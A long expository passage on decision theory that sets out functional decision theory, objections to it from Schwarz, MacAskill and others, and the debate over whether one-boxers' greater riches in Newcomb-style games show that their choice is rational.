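The formula borrows an operation, written "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To "do" something to a variable in a model is to set its value and update only what lies downstream of it. Let P be the agent's probabilities, G a graph of what depends on what, x her observations and V the utility of the outcome. In this notation CDT selects the act a that maximises

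E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

and FDT selects the a that maximises

E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a)).

The quotation marks indicate a variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of her own procedure. She can include it without knowing its value. In CDT's formula, she updates her probabilities on an observation and intervenes on her physical act. In FDT's formula, instead of doing either, she intervenes on the variable for her procedure's output given that observation.

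### Opaque boxes and transparent ones

In Newcomb's problem with a 99 per cent accurate predictor, the output "one box" has an expected value of $990,000 and the output "both boxes" $11,000, as in EDT, so FDT recommends taking one box. But EDT also counts correlations that have nothing to do with the agent's procedure, so it advises against smoking in the Smoking Lesion, whereas FDT recommends smoking.

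According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent who knows that she follows FDT will leave the extra $1,000 even though she can be 99 per cent sure that the box is full. To evaluate taking both boxes, she has to suppose that her function gives that output, and on this supposition the box is probably empty. She doesn't believe that her choice sends a signal into the past. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the argument from dominance, because it compares the two acts while holding the prediction fixed. They liken this to imagining that a working calculator gives a different answer to the same sum. If one instead holds fixed the fact that predictions match acts, one-boxing is dominant. On their view every theory has its own version of dominance, so dominance can't settle which theory is right.

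The second difference between the formulas matters when both boxes are transparent. In Drescher's version, the predictor fills the large box if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. An agent who sees two full boxes evaluates her output for the observation "full" without treating the million as settled, because that output helps to determine whether she sees a full box at all. Let q be the agent's probability that she would take both boxes if she saw the large one empty.

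Output "one box" when full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + q × $10

Output "both" when full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + q × $990

Leaving the $1,000 is far better whatever q is, so she leaves it even though she can see the million. If she finds the large box empty, she takes both, because this predictor doesn't consider what she would do in that case. FDT likewise tells Parfit's hitchhiker to pay the driver once she is in the city.

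Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this looks strange. They answer that followers of EDT and CDT would both commit in advance to leaving the $1,000, and that it should be rational to predictably act as one would have committed to act. They also expect the correct theory to recommend its own use. CDT does not, since an agent who follows it and can rewrite her own procedure would stop using it for future problems.

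### Which prizes an output can reach

In functional decision theory, "get the million" is still an aim, not an option. But the agent now chooses among outputs of her decision procedure, so she can pursue a payoff that depends on her output even if her physical act comes too late to affect that payoff.

The visitor with the form headed "Request for money" shows where this stops. She gets $1,000 for handing it in, and the predictor may have put a million in her box the day before. Suppose that he never makes mistakes and that she decides by FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss this case, but their procedure gives the following values:

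| The box is full for visitors who | Output "leave it blank" | Output "hand it in" |
|---|---|---|
| leave the form blank | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| leave it blank for some reason other than the million | $0 | $1,000 |
| decide without comparing payoffs | $0 | $1,000 |

In the first row, she leaves the form blank to get the million, and she gets it. In the second, supposing a different output does not change her motive. She would still be leaving the form blank because that output had the better payoff, so the predictor would have left the box empty. In the third, she compares payoffs whichever output she supposes. FDT tells her to hand in the form in the second and third rows.

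A theory could let the visitor ask what would happen if she used some other procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of FDT in which the agent searches a list of other decision functions and imitates the best one. They reject it because it needs the same kind of impossible supposition as FDT. It also wouldn't help this visitor, because the predictor looks at the procedure she actually uses, which is a search for the function with the highest payoff.

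Kavka's toxin puzzle has a different result, although the billionaire pays for a state of mind. The agent couldn't intend to drink because she knew she would find no reason to drink the next day. If she follows FDT, and the scanner's finding depends on what her procedure will output when she is looking at the vial, the output "drink" is worth $1,000,000 minus the $10,000 cost of the illness, and "don't drink" is worth nothing. She will therefore drink, and because she knows this, she can intend to. Gauthier reached the same conclusion by a different argument, and Bratman's objection applies here too, because she will be ill for a day when she could have kept the money and stayed well.

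Some prizes go with the agent's output without depending on it. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, an agent has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Given the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that the house is sound, so EDT recommends paying. Let t be the probability of termites. The outputs are then worth

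"Pay": −t × $1,000,000 − (1 − t) × $1,000

"Refuse": −t × $1,000,000

and FDT recommends refusing. Her output affects whether the letter arrives, but it has no effect on the termites.

In Death in Damascus, no output of the man's decision procedure lets him survive, because Death will be in whichever city he chooses. Under FDT, he should therefore stay in Damascus and save the $1,000 that the journey to Aleppo would cost.

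### Schwarz's cases

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In one of his cases, a blackmailer threatens to reveal something that would ruin a man unless the man makes a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people's responses very reliably but not perfectly, and the man will never be in such a situation again. FDT tells him not to pay, because people whose procedure gives that output rarely receive such demands. Schwarz calls this recommendation insane, because the man is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

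Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence in a case of their own. Paying costs $1,000, exposure costs $1,000,000, and the blackmailer has a 0.0009 probability of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, against $1,000 for paying. In their view, the agent should refuse even after receiving the letter, because she does better overall by being the kind of agent who refuses. If the probability of error were above 0.001, she should pay. Parfit's islander could have made the same argument about the coconut. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts.

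In his other, less familiar case, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have been born. FDT therefore recommends having them, and he has a much worse life than a follower of CDT would have in his place.

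A commenter objected that the cases in which FDT does worse are impossible if the predictions are perfect and improbable if they are not. For example, if every ancestor was in the man's position, some first ancestor must have had children without this reason. Schwarz answered that his cases are possible because they all allow for error. He agreed that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he saw no sense, even a statistical one, in which they do better in the case about children. Whether they do depends on how one counts people who are never born. If existing miserably is better than not existing, a family that follows FDT gains by having more members. Among people who exist and face the choice, those who follow CDT are happier.

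Schwarz also denies that an agent needs FDT to get its benefits. A follower of CDT who is so proud that he would rather be ruined than submit will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. Such pride changes what the agent values, like the pill that makes people dislike asking for money. It wouldn't win him the million in the transparent boxes, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

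### A bomb in the left-hand box

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) describes a case with higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent learns from a note that the predictor expected her to take Right. She is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect anyone else or her reputation.

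FDT recommends taking Left. MacAskill gives no value for burning to death, but suppose it is as bad for her as losing D dollars. A procedure that outputs Left on seeing the bomb costs her D × 10⁻²⁴ dollars on average, because the predictor will almost always have foreseen this and put no bomb there. A procedure that outputs Right costs her $100, so Left is better if D is less than 10²⁶. But she can see the bomb and knows that taking Left will kill her. FDT therefore violates what MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain what each act will bring should take the one that brings the most utility. He says any plausible theory must satisfy this principle.

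Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of the essay, defended the recommendation using updateless decision theory, a relative of FDT that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent who follows this theory ranks policies, which assign an act to each thing she might observe, by their expected value under the probabilities she had before observing anything. Meacham's cohesive decision theory works in a similar way. Demski argues that, by this standard, an agent who sees the bomb is like a gambler who has lost a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one, and the loss doesn't show that the bet was bad. He adds that anyone who states a decision problem should say how agents come to face it and how likely that is, because that likelihood is part of the problem.

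MacAskill had an answer to an earlier version of this. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. She should choose hummus, even though her earlier probabilities favoured avocado. Demski replied that her best policy, judged in advance, was to choose whichever she turned out to like. That is correct, but it doesn't help the agent with the bomb. Following the best policy serves the agent's present interests in the sandwich case but not in the bomb case, and the dispute is over which to follow when the two conflict.

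Another commenter noticed that MacAskill does not specify what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, the prediction did not depend on how the agent responds to a bomb, and even the updateless theory lets her take Right. If it saw a bomb, she can't tell by looking whether she is the simulation. She might still take Right, reasoning that her choice matters to her only if she is real. The commenter granted that the updateless theory can't accommodate this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to histories of the world without specifying which person in them is the agent.

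### Predictors who don't model the agent

MacAskill's next objection concerns Newcomb's problem, the case that FDT was designed for. A predictor can do better than chance without any model of an agent's procedure. For example, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, the predictor could rely only on where people come from. The opaque box's contents would then be correlated with the agent's act but don't seem to depend on her decision function, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most predictors would work in some such way. If so, FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made its prediction.

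Demski suggested two replies. One is to accept two-boxing in these cases, because they are Newcomb problems for EDT but not for FDT. The other is that people's reasoning may be part of what causes the correlation. If 10 per cent of Scots take both boxes because of a fairy tale they read as children, then an agent in that group who imagines deciding differently should perhaps imagine the others doing so too. Demski admitted that such a small change might not alter the prediction. MacAskill thinks the first reply gives up much of the motivation for FDT. But that reply fits what Yudkowsky and Soares say about lesions. It also means that an agent has to know how the predictor works before she can use FDT to work out whether she can aim at the million.

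That knowledge may not give her a clear answer. MacAskill imagines a physical process that causes both a tendency to take one box and the presence of the money. In that case FDT recommends taking both boxes. If someone inspects the process and puts the money in on that basis, a follower of FDT will presumably want to take one. We can imagine intermediate cases in which whoever places the money understands less and less of what they are doing, and at some point a tiny difference has to change FDT's recommendation. Demski replied that CDT has thresholds too, since a small change in an agent's uncertainty about what causes what can change its recommendation. But MacAskill objects to the effect of a small change in how the prediction was made, which a two-boxer can ignore.

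MacAskill also doubts there is a fact about when two systems run the same algorithm. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the machine computes something different from ours, but if it means the opposite, the machine computes the same thing and writes it differently. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines whether they run the same algorithm. Demski considers this a serious challenge but thinks facts about computation are needed anyway, for instance to say which organisms are suffering. A reader of a later critique mentioned David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation, and said the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels.

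### What would follow if a function had a different output?

If a function has a certain output for a certain input, it has that output necessarily. An agent who supposes a different output is supposing something impossible, as if 6288 and 1048 had a different sum. Philosophers call conditionals with impossible antecedents "counterpossibles". Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

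*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) makes this its chief objection to the theory. Suppose a predictor uses an algorithm similar but not identical to the agent's, and the agent's algorithm outputs "one box". To apply FDT, she must know what the predictor's algorithm would have output if hers had output "both". According to the essay, there is no fact about this. If that is right, FDT recommends nothing in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact copy of her algorithm.

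The essay then examines two repairs. In the first, she asks what she would expect on learning that her algorithm takes both boxes. This question has an answer, but it brings back the correlations that FDT is supposed to ignore. If the predictor looks only for a gene correlated with two-boxing, learning that her algorithm takes one box would make her expect a full box, so she would take one box where FDT says to take both. In the second, she counts only what she would learn about other algorithms. But suppose an algorithm checks people for a lesion and, if they have it, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Not smoking would then be good news about an algorithm, and she would again give up smoking without any benefit to her health.

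Schwarz had raised related difficulties in 2018. Mathematicians who suppose something false to refute it accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If agents did the same, supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing would imply that the box is empty and also contains a million. Schwarz also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT has a different output for one problem may hold its outputs for other problems fixed. He suggests that she instead suppose something contingent, that she is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice in this problem.

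Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason successfully about unproved conjectures, although either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. People can also, to some extent, notice when others are predicting them and work out how a different choice would have changed the prediction. The formula takes the graph G as given, and CDT likewise needs a causal graph. They acknowledge that Pearl has explained how to discover causal structure from observation and experiment, and that nobody has explained how to discover the other dependencies that FDT uses.

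The comparison with CDT only partly succeeds. Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents*, notes that the supposition in CDT's formula also has several interpretations. But under any of them, a follower of CDT facing Newcomb's problem can conclude that nothing she does now changes what is in the box. Two followers of FDT could agree about every physical fact but disagree about whether the prediction varies with their output, and so one would take one box while the other took both. With an exact copy, the answer seems clear enough, and the 2026 essay makes an exception for perfect correlation. For the imperfect predictors in most of the literature, FDT depends on a judgement that the theory does not yet explain how to make.

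### A theory of choice or a design for agents?

Several critics think FDT answers a different question from the one its proponents ask. Schwarz says that comparing agents over their whole lives amounts to asking which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent to get the most utility. Even then, the best rule depends on the agent's surroundings. If the agent will meet someone who punishes followers of FDT, the engineer should build in a different rule. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* holds that decision theories are about what it is wise to do, and that how to program an AI is a separate and interesting question.

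Yudkowsky and Soares offer FDT as a normative theory of rational choice, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presents it as a rival to EDT and CDT as theories of rational action. Designing AI was also part of the motivation. Yudkowsky observed in his 2008 essay that an AI built to take both boxes would rewrite itself to take one if it expected to face Newcomb's problem. In their 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that programs are easier to copy and predict than people. They don't treat rational choice and design as separate subjects, because they reserve the word "rational" for procedures that the best theory of action would endorse.

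MacAskill borrows a distinction from moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness, which specifies which acts are right, and a decision procedure, which someone follows in order to act. In chess, the criterion for winning is checkmate, but a player who wants to win does better by following rules about developing her pieces. He reads most of what Yudkowsky and Soares say about utility as support for FDT as a decision procedure, whereas EDT and CDT are criteria of rightness. He also doubts that FDT is the best procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world she lives in, and that no human brain could do the calculations.

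His alternative is to apply CDT to everything separately. The right act is the one with the best effects, and the right character is the one it is best to have. Someone might then be right to become a person who cooperates, yet act wrongly each time she cooperates. Demski objects that this omits an obvious candidate for evaluation, the output of an algorithm given certain inputs, which he thinks is what FDT evaluates. He also thinks the best procedure should lead to the best policy, and the best policy to the best act.

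Suppose a woman could have trained herself years ago to leave the $1,000 behind, and she now sees that both boxes are full. MacAskill's view implies that she would have been right to train herself and that she should now take both boxes. If she did train and it worked, she will leave the $1,000, which on his view is a mistake caused by training she was right to do. Under FDT, she should leave the $1,000 whether or not she trained.

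## What the agent aims at, and whether riches show rationality, 2008 to 2024

One-boxers and two-boxers both want money but disagree about what someone who wants money should do. In *Two-boxing is irrational*, the philosopher Harold Noonan argues that two-boxers have a more basic problem, because they can't name any intelligible aim that taking both boxes serves better than taking one.

### What is a two-boxer trying to get?

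Noonan considers a "committed" two-boxer, who has decided to take both boxes and believes that she will, but hasn't yet done it. She can say only that she is trying to get more than she would get if she took one box. She can't say that she is trying to get the most money, because she expects a million if she takes one box and a thousand if she takes both. She also can't say that she is trying to get at least a thousand, because taking one box would very probably get her that too.

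That aim contains a "would", and Noonan thinks such aims can't justify an act by themselves. His principle, RATGEN, applies to aims that an agent can state only with a subjunctive conditional, a statement of what would happen if something else were the case. On this principle, such an aim justifies an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it gives her a further aim that the act achieves and that she can state without a subjunctive conditional.

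He gives the example of a businessman who wants to do better in every deal than his rival would have done in his place. The businessman can make $900,000 easily, $2 million honestly but with effort, or $3 million dishonestly, and he believes the rival would have made $1 million. This gives him the plain aim of making more than $1 million, which rules out the easy deal. It gives him no reason to prefer one of the remaining two deals over the other, because both beat the rival.

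The argument has seven steps:

1. Even a committed two-boxer can't deny that she will get more than nothing if she takes one box, since all the evidence points to a million.
2. So she can't justify taking both boxes instead of one just by saying that she will get more than nothing.
3. She can't justify it just by saying that she will get more than she would from one box, because that violates RATGEN.
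4. She can't justify it in any other way.
5. If a committed agent can't justify her choice, acting on it isn't rational.
6. So two-boxing isn't rational for a committed two-boxer.
7. So two-boxing is irrational.

Step 3 relies on a contrast with the businessman. Once the two-boxer has decided, she believes that the opaque box is empty, so her plain aim is to get more than nothing. By step 1, she could also achieve that by taking one box, whereas the businessman couldn't beat $1 million with the easy deal. A committed one-boxer instead aims to get a million, and he doesn't expect to get it by taking both boxes.

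Step 1 works only for an agent who keeps some doubt about what she will do. It is odd for someone who believes the box is empty to add that she will get a million if she takes it alone. Noonan answers that her decision gives her no new reason to deny this conditional. If she isn't quite certain that she will take both boxes, her probability for the million given one-boxing is as high as before. If she is certain, that probability is undefined, so it gives her no reason to affirm the conditional either.

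The businessman's case doesn't fully support RATGEN. It shows that an aim with a "would" in it can justify an act by producing a plain aim, but not that such an aim can justify an act only in this way. In most choices, the same act serves both kinds of aim. Someone who accepts a free $10 will have more money than if she refuses it, and she will also have more than she would have had if she had refused. An act can serve one aim without the other only when it is evidence of something that it doesn't affect.

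Suppose a disease has a mild form and a severe form, and a medicine adds a year of life in either case. The severe form also makes people more likely to choose the medicine, without their noticing. On average, people who take it live another five years, and those who decline it live another twenty. A patient who wants only a long life can't say that she expects to live longer if she takes the medicine than if she doesn't, but she can say that she will live a year longer than she would without it. That seems an excellent reason to take the medicine, but RATGEN rules out that reason.

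A two-boxer can also deny that her aim is to get more than she would from one box. Noonan says she can reject RATGEN only by claiming to care about nothing else, but she can care about money and use the "would" to explain how an act serves that aim. Ahmed's causal and evidential principles assume the same aims but differ in how they take an act to serve them. Noonan notes that Lewis said openly that counterfactual conditionals are what convince two-boxers. Noonan is right that a two-boxer can't name a sum that she expects to get from both boxes but not from one, though EDT and CDT disagree about whether she needs to.

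A referee suggested that the two-boxer could aim to leave no money on the table. Noonan replies in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option* that this aim isn't part of wanting as much money as possible. A two-boxer leaves no money behind, but she expects to take away almost a million less than a one-boxer does.

He also describes a case in which nobody can take all the money. An opaque box contains a million dollars and a firebomb. The agent must open it together with one of two transparent boxes, which hold $900 and $1,000. If the predictor expected her to choose the $1,000, he rigged both transparent boxes so that opening either one burns the million. Choosing the $1,000 always brings $100 more than choosing the $900 would, so the reasoning behind two-boxing favours it. But she leaves some money behind whichever she chooses, so the referee's aim can't be what generally justifies such choices.

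### The argument from riches

One-boxers can also argue from results, without any principle about aims. Ahmed and Price (2011) do this in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, and Weatherson (2024) sets out their argument in steps in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*. One-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing in Newcomb problems, and everyone can see this, so one-boxing foreseeably does better. CDT is therefore committed to the foreseeably worse option. Ahmed and Price conclude that if everyone knows that the strategy that is irrational according to CDT does better on average, playing that strategy is rational. Their argument compares the returns to acts, whereas Yudkowsky's demand that rational agents should win applies to whole ways of deciding.

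In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells warns against adding the premise that a choice is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return. EDT maximises expected return in this sense, so the premise assumes that EDT is correct. Wells therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, from the fact that one-boxers are richer to the conclusion that they choose rationally.

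Two-boxers instead say that one-boxers end up richer because they had better opportunities, even though they took the worse option each time. One-boxers usually choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while two-boxers usually choose between nothing and $1,000. Wells traces this explanation to Gibbard and Harper, and Lewis and James Joyce endorsed it.

Wells illustrates this with a game called Bluecomb. An observer fills the opaque box only for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and others both, the one-boxers will be much richer, but nobody would conclude that taking one box is wise. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans people's brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have. He thinks having this property is good luck, like having blue eyes in Bluecomb.

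An evidentialist can accept what Wells says about Bluecomb but reject the comparison with Newcomb's problem. A player who knows her eye colour learns nothing more about the box from her choice, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes. The person in Newcomb's problem doesn't know what the scan found, and her choice is evidence about it. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* objects to the reply on different grounds. In a Frankfurt case, a person acts of his own accord, but a hidden device would have forced him to do the same thing if he had been about to do otherwise. According to the paper, anyone who accepts the usual view that such a person lacks opportunities can't also say that two-boxers never had the opportunity to get more.

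### Games that leave evidentialists poorer

Some two-boxers tried to answer the argument with games in which followers of CDT get richer than followers of EDT. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions, and that EDT violates this requirement. One of his examples involves baseball.

The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90 per cent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. The agent must bet on each game. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win it.

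If he says she will win, EDT recommends the Red Sox, because winning that bet pays $2 and not $1. If he says she will lose, EDT again recommends the Red Sox, because losing that bet costs $1 and not $2. CDT, as Meacham describes the case, ignores the announcement, since it doesn't affect the game, and recommends the Yankees. The average results per game are

Yankees: 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70

Red Sox: 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

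so over ten games a follower of CDT can expect to be $7 ahead and a follower of EDT $7 behind.

Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong set of acts. According to Schwarz, Ahmed says in his 2014 book that what is foreseeable depends on the agent's evidence when she chooses. Among people told they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox get $2 and those who bet on the Yankees get $1. People told they will lose also do better by betting on the Red Sox. So at the time of each bet, EDT doesn't recommend the foreseeably worse option. The loss of $7 appears only if we average over the games and ignore what the predictor said.

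The $7 gain for CDT is also doubtful. Suppose the predictor tells a follower of CDT that she will lose, and she expects to bet on the Yankees. She must then believe that the Yankees will lose, so CDT recommends the Red Sox. Wells shows that CDT favours the Yankees only if she thinks they have more than a two-thirds chance of winning. Once she is told she will lose, she can think this only if she thinks she is less than one-third likely to bet on them. If she also expects to follow her theory, she can't settle on the Yankees. The $7 calculation assumes that she has no beliefs about which bet she will make.

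Wells designed a game to avoid this problem. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill that the agent will have to pay. She can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying gets her nothing extra. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay, and sets a light as follows:

| | Cheque in the box | Bill in the box |
|---|---|---|
| He predicts that she will take it for free | On | On or off, by a coin toss |
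| He predicts that she will pay $3,000 | On or off, by a coin toss | Off |

She can look at the light before choosing. If she would rather not see it, she must pay a fee of $2,000.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and she sees that the light is on. Paying $3,000 would then be conclusive evidence of a cheque, because with that prediction the light is on only if there is one. Taking the box for free would leave the chance of a cheque at two thirds. If the light is off, taking the box for free would be conclusive evidence of a bill, and paying would leave a one-third chance of a cheque. For EDT the values are

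| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

so EDT recommends paying for the box whatever the light shows. Before she looks, however, the chance of a cheque is one half whichever she does. Paying is then worth −$2,000 on average and taking the box for free is worth $1,000. A follower of EDT who foresees what she will do if she looks will therefore pay the $2,000 fee, take the box for free, and lose $1,000 a game on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average.

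Here worse opportunities can't explain the poorer player's losses, because a fair coin toss determined the box's contents for both players before the predictor did anything. Wells concludes that EDT gives irrational advice. An evidentialist would avoid the fee if she could bind herself in advance to take the box for free. Wells replies that neither she nor the follower of CDT can bind herself, so that inability can't explain why one does worse.

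Weatherson reports Ahmed's reply that the two players don't face the same decision when they consider the fee. Each knows which theory she will follow later, so they have different evidence about what will happen if they look. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Ahmed. Weatherson answers that the players in Newcomb's problem differ in the same way, because the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer expects an empty one. If this difference makes the comparison unfair in Wells's game, it also makes it unfair in Newcomb's problem, for which one-boxers devised the argument.

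### Paying for better news

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case in which the agent pays for something that affects neither his prospects nor any later decision. Kidnappers secretly toss a fair coin. They will free John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before doing either, they put him through two rounds in a cell, and in each round a light flashes red or green. The chance of red is 90 per cent if the coin landed tails and 10 per cent if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that any later round shows red. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, so he doesn't know which round he is in, but he is certain that he will make the same choice whenever he sees red.

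If he doesn't pay, a red light makes him 90 per cent confident that he will be tortured. If he is someone who pays, a red light tells him less, since it may be red only because he rigged it. The average number of red lights over the two rounds shows how much less:

| | Red lights after tails | Red lights after heads | Proportion after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| John doesn't pay | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.900 |
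| John pays | 1.89 | 0.29 | about 0.867 |

EDT recommends paying, because the probability of torture is about three percentage points lower given that John pays, which is easily worth a dollar. CDT and FDT recommend keeping the dollar, because nothing John does or decides affects the coin.

People who pay get tortured just as often as people who don't, and they are a dollar or two poorer. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore use Ahmed and Price's steps against EDT: not paying has a better average return, everyone can see this, and so EDT is committed to the foreseeably worse option. The case needs only a man who knows that he would act the same way twice, not an expert predictor. An early version depended on a disputed view about how someone who doesn't know what time it is should use evidence. Isaacs and Levinstein remove this dependence by making one flash bright and the other dim.

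An evidentialist might still say that we should count occasions rather than people, because torture follows a red light less often when the person who sees it pays than when he doesn't. This is true only because people who pay produce extra red lights, some of them on days when they were going to be freed anyway. Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to a migraine sufferer whose warning service will also send false alarms if he pays a fee. Paying makes each warning weaker evidence of a migraine, but it doesn't reduce the number of migraines he has.

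### Wealth held and wealth created

A two-boxer who rejects the argument from riches may still want rationality to have some connection with money. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* develops one through a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe first tries to compare them under equal opportunities, but this is hard to arrange. In one game, a predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time puts $100 behind whichever of two doors he expects the player not to open. If the women open different doors and he predicts both well, the money will usually be behind a different door for each of them. To give them the same opportunities, Chloe has to imagine that one of them is unpredictable, although both know that neither is.

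She then decides to compare the wealth that their choices create. An heir's fortune doesn't show that he invests well, because most of it was there before he invested anything. For a choice between two acts, the formula is

Earned(A) = Σ P(K | A) × [V(A & K) − V(B & K)]

where B is the other act and each K is one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses. The probabilities are those the agent has on the supposition that she chooses A, as in EDT. But the bracket compares both acts in the same circumstances, as in CDT. Chloe's view is that choosing A is irrational if B would earn more.

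In a further game, envelope Y contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing if he expected her to take X. He is right 90 per cent of the time in this game and in Newcomb's problem. The average results are

| Choice | Receives | Would have received from the other choice | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $901,000 | −$1,000 |
| Both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
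| Either door | $20 | $80 | −$60 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

Chloe's rule recommends both boxes, permits either door, and requires envelope X.

Noonan found the aim of getting "more than I would otherwise get" unintelligible as a justification. Gallow gives it a definite amount for each act, which an agent can use to choose. That answers the suspicion that the aim is empty, but it doesn't show that someone who wants money should adopt it. Erica and Chloe disagree about this, and neither persuades the other. Erica points out that she gets $20 from her envelope while Chloe averages $10. Chloe accepts this and says that rational people can end up poor because they are rational. Erica replies that leaving the thousand behind is evidence that the million is there, and that this is enough for her to take credit for it.

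Weatherson uses the same causal theory to build a game in which it makes people richer than EDT does. A player sees how a fair coin landed and says "Up" or "Down". A demon who hasn't seen the coin hears her answer and guesses how it landed. He has already predicted, almost infallibly, what she would say after heads and what she would say after tails. If her answer tells him nothing, or surprises him, he tosses a coin of his own to choose his guess. Her payoffs, in units of utility, are

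| Coin and answer | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends "Up". After tails, EDT compares what the agent gets from each answer if it is predicted correctly. If she says "Up" after both heads and tails, the demon learns nothing from her answer and she averages 34. If she says "Down" after tails, he guesses correctly and she gets 44. EDT therefore recommends "Down", so the demon always knows how the coin landed and she averages 42 over the whole game.

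On Gallow's theory, "Up" after tails earns 12, because she averages 34 and would have averaged 22 by surprising the demon with "Down". Saying "Down" earns only 4, since she gets 44 and would have got 40 by misleading him with "Up". She therefore says "Up" whatever the coin shows, the demon has to guess, and her average is

(40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

Ahmed's reply to Wells doesn't apply here. Players who see tails have the same beliefs about the game so far whichever theory they follow, since everyone would have said "Up" after heads.

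Weatherson doesn't conclude that EDT is false. If the 400 in the table were less than 60, followers of EDT would do better on average. But that payoff is available only after heads, when the theories agree, so it has no bearing on what to say after tails, when they disagree. The average shows which theory would have been better to adopt before the coin toss. EDT and Gallow's theory both evaluate acts by what can still happen, so Weatherson thinks followers of EDT can't coherently appeal to such averages. He leaves open whether followers of FDT can. Greene, who tests theories rather than acts, would regard the average as the right thing to measure.

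### Whose results should an agent compare?

A record of results is relevant to a choice only if the people in it faced the same choice, and Schwarz distinguishes three ways of deciding whether they did. Ahmed groups people by what they knew when they chose, and one-boxers then do better in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz groups them by everything relevant that lay outside their control, including the contents of the box, and two-boxers then do better by $1,000. Defenders of FDT group them by a more general description of the game, which puts a person who sees a full transparent box together with one who sees an empty box. People who leave the $1,000 then do best. Schwarz prefers his own grouping but admits that he can't defend it without assuming what he wants to prove, and he thinks the others can't defend theirs either.

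The philosopher Adam Bales reached a similar conclusion in 2018. He proposed that a comparison is fair only if people's circumstances are the same except for their decisions and the things those decisions make a difference to. If making a difference means causing, the contents of the box must be the same for everyone, and the one-boxers' wealth doesn't show that one-boxing is rational. If an act also makes a difference to whatever it is evidence for, the contents may vary and the argument from riches succeeds. A one-boxer who uses the argument has therefore already rejected CDT. Bales calls this a deadlock, as Lewis had called it a standoff.

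On any of these views, someone who reads the record before the predictor examines her has a reason to become a one-boxer if she can. Once the boxes are in front of her, she will treat the record as a reason to take one box if she follows EDT, but if she follows CDT she can accept every figure in it and still take both.

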